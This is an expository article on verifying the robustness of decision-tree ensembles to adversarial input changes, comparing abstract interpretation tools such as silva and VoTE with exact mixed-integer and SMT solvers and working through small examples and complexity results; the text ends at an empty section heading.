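# Complete and incomplete robustness verification of decision-tree ensembles: what abstract interpretation can and cannot decide

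## Tree ensembles, robustness, and the meaning of "sound" and "complete"

A decision-tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a short branching sequence of comparisons. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the best-known types. Organisations use these models for tasks such as malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering, where someone can gain from a wrong prediction. A small, well-chosen change to an input is often enough to cause one. Robustness verification tries to prove that, for a particular model and input, no change within stated limits causes a wrong prediction.

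Some methods use an exact solver, which searches until it finds a harmful change or rules all of them out. Others use abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing computer programs. It runs a program on descriptions of whole sets of inputs, and it never misses a possible behaviour but may include impossible ones. Surveys usually classify exact solvers as "complete" and abstract interpretation as "incomplete". Yet in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) call program analysis by abstract interpretation "inherently incomplete" and later report that silva, a verifier built on it, is sound and complete for ordinary tree ensembles. The two statements are compatible when the terms are defined carefully.

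### From trees to boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature xᵢ of the input with a threshold k. The input goes to the left child if xᵢ ≤ k and to the right child otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which stores a class or a score. Some trees test several features at once, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom contain them, partly because they take a lot of computation to build.

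Each comparison involves a single feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, a product of one interval per feature. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes by walking down from the root, whose box is the whole input space. If a node compares a feature with the threshold k, and its box has the interval (l, r] for that feature, then the left child's interval is (l, min(r, k)] and the right child's is (max(l, k), r]. The other intervals stay the same. Computing all the boxes takes time proportional to n × d for a tree with n nodes and d features.

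In a simple example, the root of a tree tests whether x₁ ≤ 10. Inputs that fail go to a leaf labelled +1. Inputs that pass are then tested on x₂ ≤ 5, and are labelled +1 if they pass and −1 if they fail. The only leaf box with the class −1 is therefore the region where x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 5. Leaf boxes never overlap and together they fill the input space, so a list of the boxes and their values fully describes the tree.

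Ensembles differ in how they grow their trees and in how they combine them. A random forest consists of trees that the learning algorithm grows independently, each on a random subset of the features, and its prediction is a majority vote or an average of the trees' class scores. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of its predecessors, and the prediction comes from the sum of their outputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, cover both with one formula:

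f(x) = p(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x)),

where tᵢ(x) is the output of tree i. For a random forest the function p divides by the number of trees; for a boosted classifier it is the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Neither operation changes which class comes out on top, so a verifier can work with the bare sum. A majority vote fits too, if each leaf contributes 1 to its preferred class and 0 to the rest. With only two classes, one number per leaf suffices and the sign of the total gives the prediction.

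The sum is constant wherever one leaf box from each tree overlaps with the others, so the ensemble also divides the input space into boxes with a fixed prediction on each. An exact answer is possible because the number of boxes is finite. That number can still be very large, because K trees with n leaves each allow up to nᴷ combinations of leaves, though many are empty.

### Stability, robustness and the exact radius

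Any claim of robustness presupposes an attacker. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, model the attacker as a function A that assigns to each input x a set A(x), the perturbation set, containing every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. The most common choice is the L∞ ball of radius ε, in which every feature may move by at most ε:

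{x′ : |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i}.

This ball is a box, so it has the same shape as the leaves. Other attackers are limited in how many features they can alter or in the total change they can make, and their perturbation sets are not boxes.

A model is stable on x if its prediction is the same everywhere in A(x). It is robust on x if that prediction is also correct. The second condition matters because a model that gives every input the same class is stable but useless. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, the paper that introduced silva, measured both properties on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For a forest of 5 trees with depth 5, 20.2% of the test images were stable and 18.0% were robust. The other 2.2% were stable but not robust because the forest gave the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set. With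 50 trees of depth up to 25, the difference shrank to about 0.1 percentage points, so for accurate models it matters little which figure a paper reports.

Testing every altered input is infeasible. In the MNIST experiments, the attacker could make each of 784 pixels one step brighter or darker on a scale of 256, or leave it unchanged. A person would hardly notice the change, but this already gives 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits. Checking each tree separately is not enough either. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees and an input with x₁ = 11, which the attacker may move anywhere between 9 and 13. One tree is wrong if the value drops to 10 or below, another is wrong if it rises above 12, and the third is correct throughout the range. The ensemble is still robust because no single value of x₁ makes two trees wrong, so the majority vote is always correct.

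So far ε has been fixed. One can also look for the smallest change that succeeds. With y as the correct prediction on x, the exact radius is

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change that δ makes to any one feature. In the small tree above, the input (13, 4) has the class +1. To reach the −1 box an attacker must lower x₁ by 3 and raise x₂ by slightly more than 1. The L∞ norm counts only the larger of the two, so r* = 3, and the prediction is safe for every ε below 3. For a single tree this calculation, repeated over all leaves with the wrong class, gives the exact radius. For an ensemble it is far harder, and many methods settle for a certified radius: a number that they can prove to be no greater than r*. A procedure that answers the yes-or-no question for any fixed ε also yields r*, to any desired precision, by binary search over ε.

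### What a verifier can answer

For a fixed input and perturbation set, a verifier can prove robustness, find a real counterexample (an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction), or do neither and leave the input undecided. The internal checker in VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, returns these three outcomes as Pass, Fail and Unsure. Other tools report only "verified" or "not verified", so "not verified" covers both attackable and undecided inputs.

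*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines a verifier as sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can always recognise a true one. Soundness is the minimum requirement, because a proof that might be wrong is of no use as a proof. Urban and Miné warn, however, that complete tools for neural networks typically guarantee soundness only for exact real arithmetic and ignore computers' rounding errors. An incomplete verifier can fail to prove that a robust input is robust, and if it reports that input as possibly attackable, it raises a false alarm. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction by calling verification complete when the answer "not verified" guarantees that a counterexample exists.

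An attack algorithm does a different job. It searches for an alteration that changes the prediction, and if it finds one of size s, then r* is at most s. If it finds nothing, the input may be robust or the search may have been poor. Attacks thus bound the exact radius from above and sound verifiers bound it from below:

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ size of the best attack found.

The same holds for a whole test set. The share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound on the model's true robustness, and the share of inputs that are correctly classified and that no attack has broken is an upper bound. The undecided inputs account for the difference between the two bounds. Only an attack that finds a counterexample whenever one exists would eliminate this difference, and such an attack would be a complete verifier.

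| Procedure | Can it certify an attackable input as robust? | Can it leave a robust input without a proof? | Can it leave an attackable input undecided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier, run to the end | No | No | No |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete verifier, stopped by a time limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack algorithm | No, it issues no proofs | Yes, always | Yes |

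The row on time limits describes ordinary practice. Ranzato and Zanella allowed silva one second per image, and for their forest of 50 trees with depth up to 25 they could report stability only as 43.1% ± 1.5 percentage points, because about 300 of the 10,000 test images had no answer. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that exact verification takes between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and that run time grows exponentially with the size of the model. A complete verifier is guaranteed to give an answer only with enough time and memory, so a user with a deadline may not get one.

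Terminology varies between papers. Li and colleagues count a certified robust input as a true positive, so a robust input without a certificate is a false negative. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) follows the same convention. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same error a false positive, because it treats a violation as the positive case. It also defines completeness without requiring soundness, so a complete method raises no false alarms but may miss violations. By that definition, an attack algorithm that reports a violation only when it has found a counterexample would be complete. In work on tree ensembles, "complete verifier" generally means one that is also sound.

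### Two uses of "complete"

A deeper confusion arises because "complete" in abstract interpretation can describe a single operation instead of a verifier. Ranzato and Zanella use the word both ways. An abstract operation is complete, or exact, when the set description it returns covers exactly the results that the original operation can produce from the described inputs. Consider the box in which x₁ lies between 9 and 13 and x₂ between 0 and 5. The inputs in it that satisfy x₁ ≤ 10 form another box, so this comparison is exact on boxes. The inputs that satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 form a triangle, and any box that contains the triangle also contains points that fail the test.

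A complete verifier, by contrast, settles every case. Exact comparisons are not enough, because an analysis may still lose information when it adds up the trees' outputs. The steps need not all be exact, however, if the verifier can split the perturbation set into smaller pieces whenever the result is inconclusive. Ranzato and Zanella's main theorem connects the two notions by showing that if the abstract domain (the family of set descriptions in use) is exact for every comparison in the trees, their splitting algorithm returns "stable" exactly when the ensemble is stable on the described set. This settles robustness on a correctly classified input only if the description also matches the perturbation set exactly, as a box does for the L∞ ball.

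The meanings of "complete" are easy to confuse. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a verifier complete if it computes exact bounds on the model's outputs over the perturbation set. But exact bounds for each class separately may not settle whether the model is robust. Suppose a model gives two classes the scores 0.4 and 0.3 on part of the set, and 0.8 and 0.7 on the rest. The exact ranges, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.7, overlap, although the first class always scores higher.

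The statements by Urban and Miné are consistent once the two meanings are distinguished. Their remark about inherent incompleteness concerns analysers for general programs, where Rice's theorem rules out any automatic tool that decides correctness in every case. This barrier does not apply to a tree ensemble, which has finitely many boxes, each with a constant prediction. However, deciding whether an arbitrary ensemble is robust is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Researchers have responded to this difficulty in four ways.

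- Solve exactly: Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search for the nearest successful alteration into a mixed-integer linear program and let a solver find the optimum.
- Accept bounds: Chen and colleagues compute a certified radius that improves the longer the algorithm runs, so that a user can stop at any time and keep a valid result.
- Refine the abstraction: VoTE and silva begin with a coarse analysis of the whole perturbation set and split it until every piece has a definite answer.
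- Change the model: Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles of a restricted form, for which exact verification takes only polynomial time.

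## Why a single pass over boxes leaves some robust inputs unproved

A one-pass analysis evaluates the ensemble once on the whole perturbation set, without splitting the set. This way of applying abstract interpretation to trees requires the least computation, and every proof it gives is valid. But it leaves some robust inputs undecided, including some for which the model's score is constant over the perturbation set. The analysis loses the most precision when it adds up the trees' outputs.

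### Computing with sets of inputs

In abstract interpretation, which the Cousots published in 1977, every abstract domain has a concretization function γ that maps each description in the domain to the set of points it stands for. The descriptions in silva are boxes, which are lists of intervals, one per feature. The box ([9, 13], [0, 5]) consists of four numbers, and γ maps it to a rectangle containing infinitely many points.

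An abstraction function α works in the opposite direction, mapping a set of points to a description. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani require that X ⊆ γ(α(X)) for every set X, so a description may add points but never omit any. With boxes, α returns the smallest box containing the set. For the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), this is the unit square, which also contains (0, 1) and infinitely many other points.

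Operations need abstract versions too. If f is an operation on points, then a function f♯ on descriptions is a sound over-approximation of f when

{f(x) : x ∈ γ(a)} ⊆ γ(f♯(a)) for every description a.

An analysis that chains operations together is sound if each step covers every possible result, but it may not be exact even when each step is. For example, a program might set y = x and then z = x − y, where x lies between 0 and 1. The interval for y is [0, 1], which is exact. Subtracting [0, 1] from [0, 1] gives [−1, 1], which is also exact for two numbers that vary independently. But y always equals x, so z is always 0. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (Zheng and Yao, 2026) states the general rule that composing the best abstractions of two functions does not always give the best abstraction of the combined function. A tree ensemble is simpler than most programs because it has no loops, but it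 adds up many numbers that all depend on the same input.

### The pass, step by step

Ranzato and Zanella's scheme, with boxes as the abstract domain, starts from a box a that contains the perturbation set and then takes four steps.

1. For each tree, find the leaves whose boxes overlap with a.
2. For each label, take the lowest and highest score among those leaves.
3. Add the lowest scores over all trees, and likewise the highest, to get a range for each label's total. If the ensemble averages its trees, divide by their number.
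4. Drop a label if some other label's minimum is strictly greater than its maximum.

If only one leaf of a tree overlaps with the box a, every permitted input reaches that leaf, and the tree's contribution is exact. Only trees with several reachable leaves can introduce imprecision.

Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the last step with four labels whose totals have the ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. Label 2 is ruled out because its maximum, 2, is below label 1's minimum, 4. Label 4 is ruled out because its maximum, 4, is below label 3's minimum, 5. Labels 1 and 3 remain. The comparison has to be strict because the classifier returns both labels when two tie. Comparing label 4 only with label 1 would not rule it out, since both totals might equal 4.

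Let C(x) be the set of labels with the highest score on x, which is usually a single label, and let C♯(a) be the set of labels that remain after the pass. Ranzato and Zanella's Theorem 4.2 states that if the perturbation set A(x) lies inside γ(a), then

C♯(a) = C(x) implies that the model is stable on x.

Every altered input in A(x) also lies in γ(a), so by soundness its label is in C♯(a), which contains only the original prediction.

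The converse fails because C♯(a) may include spurious labels, which no input in the perturbation set receives. This can happen because a is larger than the perturbation set, though not for the L∞ ball. The other causes arise in the second and third steps, where the ranges can include combinations of scores that no input produces.

A spurious label looks the same as a real one, so a failed pass is not evidence of an attack. A single pass also cannot demonstrate an attack on a correctly classified input x. The perturbation set includes x, so the correct label always remains in C♯(a), and the ranges never rule out that every input in the set receives that label. The pass therefore either proves robustness or leaves the question undecided. VoTE can answer "Fail" only when it examines smaller pieces that exclude x.

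### Two trees that always cancel out

The effect of adding ranges is easiest to see with two classes and one number per leaf. Suppose an ensemble predicts the positive class when its two trees' outputs sum to more than 0. Tree A returns +3 if x ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Tree B returns −1 if x ≤ 0.5 and +3 otherwise. The input is x = 0.45 and the attacker may change it by up to ε = 0.1, so the perturbation set is the interval [0.35, 0.55].

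This interval includes values on both sides of 0.5, so both leaves of each tree are reachable and each tree has the range [−1, 3]. The sum has the range [−2, 6]. Because this includes negative numbers, the analysis cannot exclude the negative class, and the answer is undecided. Yet the true sum is 2 for every x. There are four ways to choose a leaf from each tree, and only two of them can happen:

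| Leaf of tree A | Leaf of tree B | Sum | Does any input reach both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.5 (+3) | x ≤ 0.5 (−1) | 2 | Yes |
| x ≤ 0.5 (+3) | x > 0.5 (+3) | 6 | No |
| x > 0.5 (−1) | x ≤ 0.5 (−1) | −2 | No |
| x > 0.5 (−1) | x > 0.5 (+3) | 2 | Yes |

The analysis discards information about which leaves an input can reach together. Splitting the perturbation set at 0.5 recovers this information. On [0.35, 0.5], tree A gives 3 and tree B gives −1; on (0.5, 0.55], the values swap. The sum is 2 on both pieces, which proves robustness. The tools silva and VoTE automate this kind of splitting.

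A single pass can underestimate the robust radius by any amount. No change to x alters the prediction, so the exact radius r* is infinite, but a single pass can certify only a radius of 0.05, the distance from 0.45 to the threshold. Adding trees does not help. With 50 copies of each tree, the true average score is 1, but the computed range for the average is still −1 to 3.

The analysis fails in this example because it treats the trees separately and combines the results afterwards, not because it uses intervals. Even if it recorded the exact set of outputs for each tree, it would have {−1, 3} for both, and adding the two sets would give {−2, 2, 6}, which still includes −2.

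Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, express the same bound as an inequality. Let y be the correct class, +1 or −1, and let fₜ be the output of tree t. Then

min over δ of Σₜ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ (min over δ of y·fₜ(x + δ)),

where δ ranges over all permitted changes. On the left, the attacker must choose one change and apply it to the whole ensemble. On the right, the attacker can choose a different change for each tree. A one-pass analysis thus defends against an opponent who could show every tree a different altered input. If the right-hand side is positive, the real attacker certainly fails. If it is zero or negative, the input may be robust or not.

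The two sides are equal when the perturbation set is a box and no two trees test the same feature, because the attacker can move each tree's features to their worst values without affecting the other trees. Within a box, the analysis loses precision only when trees share features, as they usually do in practice.

According to Chen and colleagues, the summed bound comes from assuming that every reachable leaf of one tree overlaps with every reachable leaf of the others. They trace the idea of combining bounds from separate trees to *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani. That paper also describes an exact procedure, which follows a path to a leaf in one tree, adds the leaf's value to a running total, and continues into the next tree only along paths that are still feasible. In the example, it would visit only the two possible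 rows of the table. A single pass avoids this enumeration and processes each leaf only once.

### How many robust inputs go unproved

Andriushchenko and Hein measured the loss on boosted trees of depth 4 by computing both the summed bound and the exact answer for eight two-class tasks. They computed the exact answer with a version of Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program. The table below converts their error rates into the percentages of test inputs that are robust and that a single pass proves robust. Features lie between 0 and 1, and each leaf stores one number, so the gap between the two percentages comes entirely from summing the trees' bounds.

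| Task | ε | Ordinary training: robust | Ordinary training: proved | Robust training: robust | Robust training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8 | 38.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 62.4 | 52.9 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
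| Traffic signs, 100 limit or roadworks | 8/255 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Traffic signs, 30 or 70 limit | 8/255 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 79.1 | 78.6 |

With ordinary training, the share of robust inputs that a single pass leaves unproved varies widely. For the digits 2 and 6, about a tenth of the test images are robust, and a single pass proves none of them. It leaves about 15% of the robust inputs unproved on cod-rna and almost none on the first traffic-sign task. With Andriushchenko and Hein's robust training method, the gap between robust and proved inputs is never more than half a percentage point.

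This may be partly because this training method minimises a loss computed from the summed bound, which favours ensembles for which the bound is tight. The thresholds probably matter too. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the robust ensemble for the digits 2 and 6 places nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. A change of up to 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel past such a threshold, so many trees have few reachable leaves and contribute little error. The ordinary ensemble has many thresholds close to 0 or 1, which the same change can cross.

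Neither explanation is complete. Andriushchenko and Hein also tested adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data and does not use the bound. On the digits 2 and 6, it produced thresholds close to 0 and 1, much like ordinary training, but the gap was only 0.8 percentage points. A single pass can evidently be accurate on models not designed for it, but its accuracy on one model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

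### When several labels share a leaf

As the previous section noted, the score ranges of two classes can overlap although one class always scores higher. With three or more classes, each leaf may store a score for every label, and this can happen even within one tree. Suppose that a perturbation set reaches two leaves, with these scores:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leaf | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
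| Second leaf | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Range | [0.36, 0.50] | [0.30, 0.40] | [0.10, 0.34] |

Both leaves predict label 1, so the tree is stable. The ranges rule out label 3, whose maximum score of 0.34 is below label 1's minimum of 0.36. They do not rule out label 2, whose maximum is 0.40, because the analysis has discarded which scores occur together.

Subtracting the scores before taking the range easily avoids this loss. Label 1 leads label 2 by 0.10 in the first leaf and by 0.06 in the second, so its lead is always at least 0.06. In an ensemble, one can add up the smallest lead from each tree, separately for each rival label. If every total is positive, the prediction cannot change. This test is never weaker than comparing separate ranges, because the smallest lead within a tree is at least label 1's minimum minus the rival's maximum. It does not help with trees A and B, because their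 leaves hold only one number each.

Some multi-class boosted models give each class its own group of trees, so each leaf holds a score for only one class. Chen and colleagues verify such a model by comparing the correct class with one rival at a time. They reverse the sign of one class's scores and combine the K trees of each class into a two-class problem with 2K trees. A single pass then loses precision only when it adds up the scores of different trees.

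In abstract interpretation terms, subtracting first amounts to using a richer domain for the scores. A box bounds each variable separately. The zones domain can also bound the difference between two variables, and the octagons domain can bound their sum as well. Either could record that label 1 leads by at least 0.06.

Richer domains take longer to run and sometimes add little precision. Zheng and Yao compared several domains on 2,006 formulas from two tools that analyse C programs, counting how many points each description includes beyond the exact set. For example, 14 pairs of positive whole numbers have a product of at most 6, but the smallest box around them contains 36 pairs. Across the formulas, average precision was 76.1% for intervals and 77.2% for octagons, while median analysis time rose from 0.48 to 4.65 seconds. These formulas describe integers in computer memory, so the percentages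 do not carry over to tree scores. In the two-leaf example, recording the difference is enough to settle the question.

### One tree is easy, several are hard

A verifier can avoid both losses if the model is a single tree. Chen and colleagues measure how far the input is from each leaf box. If the box has the interval (l, r] for feature i, then the necessary change to that feature is

- 0 if l < xᵢ ≤ r,
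- xᵢ − r if xᵢ > r,
- l − xᵢ if xᵢ ≤ l.

The L∞ distance from an input to a leaf's box is the largest change that any single feature needs to enter the box, and the smallest such distance to a leaf with a wrong label is the exact radius r*. This works because the attacker can change each feature independently, and so can reach any leaf that is closer than ε. Each leaf has a fixed label, so there are no scores to combine.

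Chen and colleagues measure distances on the way down the tree, which takes time proportional to n, the number of nodes. Computing every leaf box first would take time proportional to n × d, where d is the number of features. The algorithm keeps a number p, the largest change needed so far. A split restricts only one feature, so at each child the algorithm computes the change needed for that feature and replaces p if the new value is larger.

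The small tree from the previous section shows how this works. Its root tests x₁ ≤ 10, its second node tests x₂ ≤ 5, and the input is (13, 4). At the root, p = 0. The right child needs no change and is a leaf with the original label, +1, so it is irrelevant. To enter the left child, x₁ must fall from 13 to 10, so p = 3. The leaf with x₂ ≤ 5 also has the label +1, so it is irrelevant too. The leaf with x₂ > 5 has the label −1 and needs x₂ to change by 1, which is less than 3, so p stays at 3. The result is r* = 3, as before. The published pseudocode starts the running minimum over leaves at 0, but it should start at infinity, because starting at 0 would make every radius 0.

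The radii of individual trees do not determine the radius of an ensemble. Trees A and B each change their prediction just above 0.5, but the ensemble of the two never changes its prediction. An attack on an ensemble requires a single input that lies in a suitable leaf box of every tree, so a verifier has to consider combinations of leaves.

With two trees this is still manageable. If each has 32 leaves, there are at most 1,024 pairs to check. With 50 such trees there are about 10⁷⁵ combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification of K trees, with at most n leaves each and d features, takes time of the order of

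min(nᴷ, (2Kn)ᵈ).

The second expression is useful when there are few features. It is about 10 million for 50 trees with 32 leaves each and two features, but far too large to help for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed, but the bound grows exponentially when both increase.

Tree depth also matters. Andriushchenko and Hein give an algorithm that exactly verifies an ensemble of T decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, in time proportional to T log T. Each stump depends on one feature, so the algorithm groups the stumps by feature. Within each group, it sorts the thresholds and finds the lowest total that the attacker can cause by moving that feature. An L∞ attacker can move every feature independently, so the sum of these lowest totals is the ensemble's exact minimum.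 Trees A and B are both stumps on x, so the algorithm adds them before finding the minimum and gets the correct answer of 2. In deeper trees, a leaf can depend on several features, so the worst value for one feature may depend on the values of others, and the verifier can no longer treat the features one at a time.

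## The case for exact solvers: mixed-integer programming and SMT

A one-pass analysis fails on trees A and B because it lets each tree receive a different altered input. An exact solver avoids this by encoding the whole ensemble as one set of constraints on a single altered input shared by all the trees. It then searches for an input that satisfies the constraints and changes the prediction. General-purpose solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) or satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can do this. MILP means optimising a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. SMT means deciding whether a logical formula that includes arithmetic has a solution.

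With enough time, either kind of solver gives a definite answer for every input. If the prediction can change, the solver returns an altered input that changes it, which anyone can check by running the model on that input. If the solver also minimises the size of the change, the result is the exact radius r* rather than a lower bound. The user can add any linear condition on the altered input, including conditions that a box cannot express. The drawback is running time, since no known algorithm is fast on every ensemble.

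### Why every complete method can be slow

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input gives an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

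The proof turns any such formula into a tree ensemble. Each logical variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if its value is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one combination of truth values makes a clause false, so only one path through its tree represents a false clause. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses in the formula, and all the other leaves have the value 1. In a formula with 13 clauses, for example, the tree for "a or not b or c" returns −13 if a is false, b is true and c is false, and otherwise returns 1.

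If some assignment makes every clause true, every tree returns 1 and the total is m. If a clause is false, its tree returns −m and the others add at most m − 1, so the total is at most −1. The ensemble can therefore reach a positive total exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm for attacking arbitrary ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The trees in this construction have a depth of only three, so shallow trees do not make the problem easy in general. The difficulty comes from many trees sharing features. It does not depend on how one measures the attacker's changes, because finding any input with the desired prediction is already hard. Unless P = NP, every complete method, including the splitting algorithms in VoTE and silva, therefore needs more than polynomial time on some ensembles. A better encoding or faster solver can only make such cases rarer.

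An answer of "robust" is generally harder to check than a successful attack. A user can confirm an attack by running the model on one input. No comparably short proof is known for robustness in general, so the user has to trust the solver or check a potentially very long record of its search.

As Kantchelian and colleagues point out, a worst-case result does not show that the ensembles people train are hard to verify. They designed their mixed-integer program to find out whether those ensembles are hard in practice.

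### The mixed-integer program

The program has a binary variable p for each distinct comparison in the ensemble, which is 1 if the altered input passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. Nodes that make the same comparison share one variable, even in different trees. Each leaf has a variable l between 0 and 1, which equals 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf.

Some combinations of comparisons are impossible. If the ensemble compares a feature with the thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, then any value that is at most τ₁ is also at most τ₂, and so on. The program rules out the impossible combinations with

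p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

Other constraints connect the comparisons to the leaves. Within each tree, the leaf variables sum to 1. At the root, the leaf variables on the "pass" side sum to p and those on the "fail" side sum to 1 − p. At a lower node the constraint is weaker:

(sum of l on the pass side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of l on the fail side).

The constraint at a node below the root has to be weaker because the input may never reach that node, in which case all the leaf variables below it are 0. Once every p is 0 or 1, these constraints force exactly one leaf variable per tree to be 1. The solver therefore never needs to branch on the leaf variables, which shortens the search.

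A further constraint requires a misclassification. If leaf i has value vᵢ and the original prediction is positive, the constraint is Σ vᵢlᵢ ≤ 0, where the sum covers every leaf of every tree.

The objective measures how much the attacker changes the input. The p variables for a feature determine which interval between thresholds its altered value lies in. The prediction is the same throughout that interval, so the attacker would choose the point closest to the original value. Because the distance to that point is fixed for each interval, a weighted sum of the p variables can express it. For the L∞ norm, the program minimises an added variable b that must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

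The small tree that tests x₁ ≤ 10 and then x₂ ≤ 5 shows the program in full. The input is (13, 4), with the class +1. Let p₁ and p₂ stand for the two comparisons. Let l₁ be the leaf for inputs that pass both (+1), l₂ the leaf for those that pass only the first (−1), and l₃ the leaf for those that fail the first (+1). The program minimises b subject to:

- 3p₁ ≤ b and 1 − p₂ ≤ b (size of the change)
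- l₁ + l₂ = p₁ = 1 − l₃ (root)
- l₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₂ (second node)
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1 (one leaf)
- l₁ − l₂ + l₃ ≤ 0 (misclassification)

Only p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 satisfy the last constraint, so the minimum is b = 3, which is the exact radius. Measuring the change in other ways requires changing only the objective. Minimising 3p₁ + (1 − p₂) gives the smallest total change, 4, and minimising p₁ + (1 − p₂) gives the smallest number of altered features, 2.

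To reach the −1 leaf, x₂ must be greater than 5, so the attacker can succeed with changes arbitrarily close to 1 but not with a change of exactly 1. Kantchelian and colleagues handle such boundaries with a margin of 10⁻⁴, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. An "exact" radius from a MILP solver is therefore correct only up to a small error.

### One shared variable settles the two-tree example

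Trees A and B both test x ≤ 0.5, so the program has a single comparison variable p. The leaf constraints make tree A's output 3p − (1 − p) and tree B's output −p + 3(1 − p). The misclassification constraint requires the sum to be at most 0, but

3p − (1 − p) − p + 3(1 − p) = 2.

The constraint reduces to 2 ≤ 0, so the program has no solution. This proves that no change of any size alters the prediction. If tree B had its own variable q, the sum would be 4p − 4q + 2, and p = 0 with q = 1 would give −2. The one-pass analysis is undecided because it allows this impossible combination of leaves.

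The ordering constraint also separates real attacks from spurious ones when thresholds are close but not equal. Suppose tree B's threshold moves to 0.501, so that q = 1 means x ≤ 0.501. The ordering constraint is then p ≤ q, which allows p = 0 and q = 1. This assignment is now a real attack, because both trees return −1 at x = 0.5005. If tree A's threshold moves to 0.501 instead and tree B's stays at 0.5, the constraint becomes q ≤ p, which excludes the attack, and the ensemble is robust again. On the perturbation set [0.35, 0.55], a one-pass analysis computes the range −2 to 6 for all three ensembles, so its result cannot distinguish the two robust ensembles from the vulnerable one.

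### Side conditions and performance

Many models represent a category, such as a country, by a group of features of which exactly one equals 1 and the others equal 0. If pᵢ = 1 means that feature i is 0, then K such features need only the extra constraint

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1.

Without it, the solver might return an input that belongs to two countries at once. The objective can also weight each feature differently, to model attackers who find some features harder to alter than others.

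The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the size of the ensemble, but solving time can grow much faster. The solver uses branch and bound. It sets a binary variable to 0 and then to 1, computes a bound on the best solution in each case, and discards any case that cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested this with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6 in MNIST. For 100 test images, they computed the smallest changes that caused a misclassification, under four measures of distance, for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees with depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees with depth up to 22. Both models had error rates of at most 0.25%, yet they were the easiest to attack of the seven models compared. For two of the others, a neural network and a kernel support vector machine, the researchers had only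 attack algorithms, so the true distances may be smaller than the reported ones.

The method was too slow for a model that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. This ensemble had 1,000 trees of depth 6, and its training data included more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so the team limited it to an hour per image, started it from an attack that a faster algorithm had found, and reported the best attack known when the hour ended.

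Such a result is only an upper bound on the exact distance, so it supports some claims better than others. The hardened model needed more altered pixels than any other model in the comparison, but this could be partly because the search missed better attacks. By the other three measures, it was easier to attack than the original boosted model, and that conclusion is secure because a better attack could only make the hardened model look weaker.

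### Formulas instead of objectives

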